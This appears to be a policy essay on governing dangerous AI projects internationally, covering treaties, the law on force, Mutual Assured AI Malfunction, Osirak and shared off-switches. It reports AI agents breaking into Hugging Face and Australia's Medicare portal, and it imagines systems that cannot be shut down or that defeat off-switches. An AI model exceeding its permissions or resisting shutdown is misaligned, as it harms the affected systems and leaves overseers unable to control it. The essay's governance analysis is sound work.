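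China's proposal puts development first. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based there. He warned that a few countries and companies might keep AI for themselves, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with developing countries. This could attract governments that feel left out and make them more willing to discuss safety. But to prevent loss of control, the organisation would need additions that China has not offered, such as inspectors or limits on training. The United States is also unlikely to accept rules from an organisation based in Shanghai.

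Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026) builds on the interests of the two leading powers and on limits that outsiders can audit. This approach needs fewer members than CIGI's but much better inspections, because each power will hold back only while it can verify that the other is doing the same.

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), look to older institutions. They argue that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. In May 2023, Robinson and her colleagues in The Elders, a group of former leaders, called for an international AI safety body.

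Their two precedents suggest different kinds of body, and AI needs some of each. Nuclear inspectors count dangerous material and look for cheating, while the WHO mainly gathers warnings, gives advice and depends on governments to let its staff in. Üzümcü's former organisation shows what a good inspectorate can and can't do. It oversaw the destruction of every chemical weapon its members had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, had not declared everything, and UN-backed investigators found that its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

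*International Agreements on AI Safety* is the most specific about who could stop a project. For projects above a set amount of computation, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of each developer's models, security and management. The network could pause development if the risk was unacceptable, but states would have to enforce the pause.

### The American case for national rules

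American officials reject most of this. Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Trump administration prefers specific, voluntary arrangements such as the channel with China.

There are practical reasons for this position besides a wish to stay ahead. National governments have courts, police and the power to demand documents. The United States could order an American company to repair its sandboxes next week, while an international agency might take years to agree on what questions to ask. Good American law would also protect many people abroad.

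A treaty could leave the countries that comply with it worse off. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had already ended its own. That treaty had no inspectors, so its failure is partly an argument for verification. But as chips improve, a training run may become easier to hide than a bioweapons factory, and inspectors could carry American methods home to a competitor. American officials who doubt that anyone will soon solve these problems have good reason not to give up their country's lead for a promise they can't verify.

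National law could also fix much of what went wrong in the Medicare case. Congress could require companies to monitor their agents and to tell a foreign government within days if an agent enters its systems. Such a law would have helped Australia more than the channel between Washington and Beijing, and Congress could pass it without any other country's agreement.

But Congress can't make a laboratory in Beijing monitor its agents, and voluntary cooperation works only when both sides want it. Under the terms announced in September, an American official worried about a Chinese project can ask about it, but his Chinese counterpart has no duty to answer.

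## Acting against a dangerous AI project in another country

A government that gets no answer about a frightening AI project abroad has to decide whether to wait or stop the project itself. Suppose a company in state A plans to start running a new system next month. State B's spies have copied the test results, and its experts conclude that nobody could shut the system down once it was connected to the internet. State A's government has seen the same results and thinks the system is safe.

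### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from using or threatening force against one another. B would break this rule by bombing the company's data centre, unless an exception applied. A cyberattack that burned out the chips would probably count as force too, since it would do the same damage as a small bomb. Secretly corrupting the system's code is harder to classify, though it might still be unlawful interference in A's affairs. Reading the company's emails is not a use of force, and no treaty bans spying in general, but A can jail any spies it catches.

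The ban has two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, though a permanent member could veto that to protect A. States can also defend themselves under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs", but nobody has attacked B.

Many governments accept that a state may act just before an attack it can see coming. The usual test dates from 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". B fails Webster's test because it has a month to warn A, publish its evidence or ask for an inspection.

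B could reply that this month is its last chance, because people may be unable to remove the system once it spreads. The British government has said since 2017 that the chance of another opportunity to act is one factor in deciding whether an attack is imminent. But the government was discussing people who intend to attack. The company in A doesn't intend to hurt anyone, and B is only predicting that its system will.

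Some governments also claim a right to use force inside a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks from its territory. The United States made this argument to the Security Council in September 2014, when it bombed the Islamic State group in Syria to help defend Iraq. Australia and Turkey made similar claims. Mexico, Brazil and other countries have questioned whether Article 51 allows this. Even supporters mostly apply the idea to armed groups that are already attacking. Before the system runs, A is "unwilling" only in the sense that it disagrees with B's experts. B's case would be much stronger if the system had escaped and was shutting down B's power stations from servers that A could not control, but by then there might be copies in ten other countries.

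A does owe B some care. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. The arbitrators in the Trail Smelter case decided in 1941 that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious harm in another, provided clear and convincing evidence establishes the harm. They also set rules for running the smelter. In the Corfu Channel case, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice found in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

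B can use these cases. If B sends A its evidence, A can't later claim that it didn't know, and A may owe compensation if it does nothing and the system causes harm. But the Trail fumes were already falling on American farms, whereas the harm B fears hasn't happened, so B may struggle to produce clear and convincing evidence. The Corfu judgment also went partly against Britain. After the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, and the court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed to deal with the danger on its territory.

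The law therefore lets B warn, protest, impose many kinds of sanction and claim damages, but leaves the decision about the system to A. That is reasonable when the danger is pollution from a smelter, but a government that expected an irreversible catastrophe would be strongly tempted to ignore the law.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that powerful states will give in to this temptation, and that the prospect of this could keep everyone safer. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

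Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could climb a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Espionage: reading developers' workplace messages and breaking into their phones.
2. Covert sabotage: stealing model weights, poisoning training data, or making chips fail more often than usual.
3. Overt cyberattacks: deleting code, or attacking a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
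4. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Suppose country A tries to build a superintelligence. Its rival, country B, is in danger if A loses control of it and at A's mercy if A keeps control. B therefore has a reason to act against the project without knowing which will happen, and A, expecting this, has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think this form of deterrence already exists because sabotage is so much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a disloyal employee could still get in.

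The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, however, because a state that starts a nuclear war can lose its cities, while a state whose AI project fails loses mainly the project. Suppose a project costs 10, would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and has an 80 per cent chance of being stopped by sabotage. Its expected value is (0.2 × 100) − 10, or 10, so an ambitious government would go ahead. Sabotage alone would deter this government only if it worked more than 90 per cent of the time. If a further penalty of 20 followed every act of sabotage, the expected value would drop to −6 and the government would not proceed. The fifth rung of the ladder offers such a penalty, but it is also the closest to war.

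### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

A state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the messaging app. They add that a state able to sabotage projects can use that threat to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies alone. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a facility was keeping to its limits, without revealing secrets.

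This answer works better for a huge training project than for a loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A foreign spy reading the staff's messages before then would not have learned this, because the staff didn't know.

Unclear thresholds are a harder problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. Laboratories could approach this gradually, as researchers hand over first the coding, then the experiments and finally the choice of what to study. B might therefore believe a recursion has begun when A thinks its laboratory is just busy and using good software. They want states to state their escalation ladders clearly and to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary consumer services,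 but they don't draw a precise line. They call defining the thresholds a "wicked" problem, one that has no final solution and needs constant adjustment.

They accept that strikes could escalate. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and want states to develop better cyberattacks so that leaders have something to try before missiles. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, as governments did with missile silos. This would save lives in a strike, but it might also make leaders more willing to order one. If the country attacked has nuclear weapons, the attacker has to guess whether it will treat the destruction of a data centre as lost property or as the start of a war.

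Covert sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure, because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. But a government that blames its own engineers has no new reason to fear its rivals and will probably try again. Tampering with the training data of a system that is already hard to control could also make it less predictable.

In the case of A and B, most steps on the ladder come too late. The company has finished training, and its engineers can copy the weights to another building in an afternoon. Six months earlier, B would have had a better chance of stopping the system but less evidence that it was dangerous.

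The threat itself is legally doubtful, since Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also covers threats of force. MAIM also protects only states that can carry out the threat. Russia might be able to sabotage an American project, but Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into, is very unlikely to bomb a data centre in Texas.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

States have bombed nuclear facilities for much the same reason that B might bomb the data centre. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that such attacks are relatively rare, so people who argue about them keep returning to one case.

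On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had started operating. The attack took less than two minutes and no Israelis died. Israel called it self-defence, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council imposed no sanctions. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, still lists the risk that other countries will regard such strikes as aggression.

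Many politicians considered the strike a triumph. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that it had caused no substantial delay.

His first reason is that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Israel estimated that the reactor could make 8 kilograms a year, France 4, the Iraqis about 2, and the CIA 1. On those figures, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb, if nobody interfered. But French technicians were always at the site, and making that much plutonium would have meant moving radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Reiter thinks the technicians would have noticed, and France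 would then have stopped supplying fuel.

The strike also seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined. He brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Iraq hid this programme from international inspectors for the rest of the decade. By Reiter's account, it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in both, so the exact scale is uncertain. Former colleagues and weapons inspectors also dispute some of the Iraqi testimony about these years.

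Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the strike, points out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. He thinks losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter answers that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had other problems designing a weapon.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and found that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. But it also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, and within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. In Reiter's account, by contrast, Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in 1979. Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter agree on the more important point, that Iraq tried harder after the strike and did so in secret.

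The American political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less safe. Such attacks don't always backfire. In 2007 Israel destroyed another reactor, this one in eastern Syria, and Syria never rebuilt it. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes may halt a programme temporarily but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

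An AI project would probably recover faster than Iraq did, as long as it could get more chips, because the engineers could start again from a saved copy of the model. They might also spread the work over several hidden sites and stop talking to foreigners about safety. But a short delay might be more useful with AI. If researchers were a year from being able to control the system, a strike that delayed the project by a year could give them the time they needed. B would have to believe both that the research was that close and that A would still use the results after being bombed.

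### A treaty with enforcement terms

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause in AI development because they expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a treaty backed by such a threat in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They aim to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely.

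The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so an unmonitored group of that size seems fairly harmless. But training methods keep improving. If they improve at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, in two years the same chips could do in less than seven months what would take them five years now. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient AI, which Scher and colleagues say they dislike.

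If B suspected A of breaking the treaty, A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, could then order an inspection, and A would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. The council could also demand more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions.

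These actions range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes. They are supposed to be a last resort, and must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the operation to annex territory or change the target country's government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The attacker needs credible evidence that the target country is breaking the limits or is about to, but it doesn't need the council's approval first. The council reviews the action afterwards.

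The treaty treats any unauthorised project above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. B would therefore only have to prove that the company's training run was too large, and no longer that its system was uncontrollable, which experts might argue about for years. But a harmless project could also become a target, unless its owners had obtained one of the exemptions that the treaty allows for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

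The draft treaty's right to strike rests on Article 51 of the UN Charter, interpreted as allowing pre-emptive action because the threat is so fast and so large. That interpretation goes well beyond Webster's test. If A had joined the treaty, B could at least argue that A had agreed to the enforcement terms, but those terms wouldn't bind A if it had stayed out. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The legal basis for a strike is therefore weakest against countries outside the treaty, which are the ones the draft relies most on force to restrain.

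Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm's sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also say that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it will work, and Osirak is a good reason for that caution.

### Shared facilities and shared off-switches

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence is meant to make strikes rarer by changing who holds the computing hardware. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few guarded facilities, starting with the largest existing ones. It would develop advanced AI there and let member states use the results, while monitoring everything the systems did in the outside world.

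The organisation could punish a member by withdrawing its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could remotely shut down computing facilities to stop the organisation or each other. As a last resort, a state with the necessary weapons could bomb a facility, and the organisation would build in remote places partly for that reason.

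In this world, the company in A would need the organisation's machines to train its system, and B's experts could watch the tests instead of stealing the results. If the experts were alarmed, B would have to persuade some other members, but nobody would need to fly over A's territory.

The United States seems unlikely to hand over most of its chips, since it has the largest share and would gain the least protection in exchange. The proposal counters that a race would be dangerous even for the leader. It also recommends that European states announce in advance how they would respond to threatening projects, starting with market restrictions and cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres, even American ones. These warnings are meant to make cooperation look safer than competition. They could also convince Washington that its allies had become enemies, and would raise the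 same legal problem as any other threat of force.

### Mistakes and abuse of power

Any power to stop dangerous projects can also be used to stop harmless ones. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, with governments deciding whether to intervene rather than laboratories deciding whether to publish. Suppose each state judges projects independently, with a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and a 60 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous one.

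| Who has to agree | Chance of stopping a harmless project | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three powers, as under MAIM | 27% | 94% |
| Both members of a two-state council, as for the treaty's inspections | 1% | 36% |
| Any six of twenty members, as with the shared off-switches | 1% | 99.8% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why requiring a sizeable minority to support action is attractive: it prevents one nervous government from acting alone without letting one reluctant government block the rest. As with the laboratories, the advantage shrinks if members make the same mistake, as several governments did about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Both alternatives to MAIM also retain a way for one state to strike alone, so the lower error rates apply only while every state is willing to wait for a vote.

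| Danger | Safeguards under MAIM | Safeguards in the draft treaty | Safeguards in the multi-sovereign proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Inspections, possibly by AI systems | Measurable limits, time to explain, inspections | Constant monitoring and a vote before a remote shutdown |
| Pretexts | Publicly known ladders that spare ordinary services | A public statement, a ban on annexation and regime change, later review | Milder penalties first, with more votes needed for harsher ones |
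| Vetoes | Any state with the means can act | Any member can act before the council agrees | A minority can order a shutdown |
| A guardian too strong to check | Rival powers restrain one another | The United States and China restrain each other | Limits on the organisation's own use of AI, fixed terms for its leaders, and off-switches that it doesn't control |

Smaller and poorer countries worry most about pretexts. MAIM has no judge, so a superpower could sabotage a rival's profitable new model and claim it was preventing a catastrophe. The treaty's review is stricter on paper, but the council acts by consensus and the draft doesn't bar a member from judging its own conduct. The United States or China could therefore block a finding that its own strike was unjustified, and China could also refuse to consent to an inspection on its soil. These are the two countries most able to build a superintelligence,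 and their conduct would be the hardest to correct under the treaty.

A coalition could avoid vetoes in the UN Security Council by setting up its own project. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, compares such a project with a UN-led one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. It expects the coalition's project to be more feasible and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China. If China doesn't join, the coalition might set off an AGI race, even though it was meant to end one.

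The treaty would also give governments new powers at home, because they would have to track AI researchers and monitor how people use large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian rulers could abuse these powers, but they argue that without a treaty, control of a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people, which would be far worse. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time to guard against something nobody could yet build.

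The worry that a guardian could become too powerful applies most directly to the multi-sovereign organisation, because it would have the best models and most of the chips. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen one. The organisation's rules would allow it to use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences. But software that keeps hackers out of a data centre might also block a shutdown command from the organisation's members.

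The off-switches would therefore have to work against an opponent cleverer than the people who designed them, whether that was the organisation's leaders with AI advice or a rogue system in its own laboratory. Members could test the switches by shutting down each facility for an hour every month, on an unannounced day. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a switch would work in an emergency, but if managers kept finding reasons to postpone the test, members would have some warning while they could still act.
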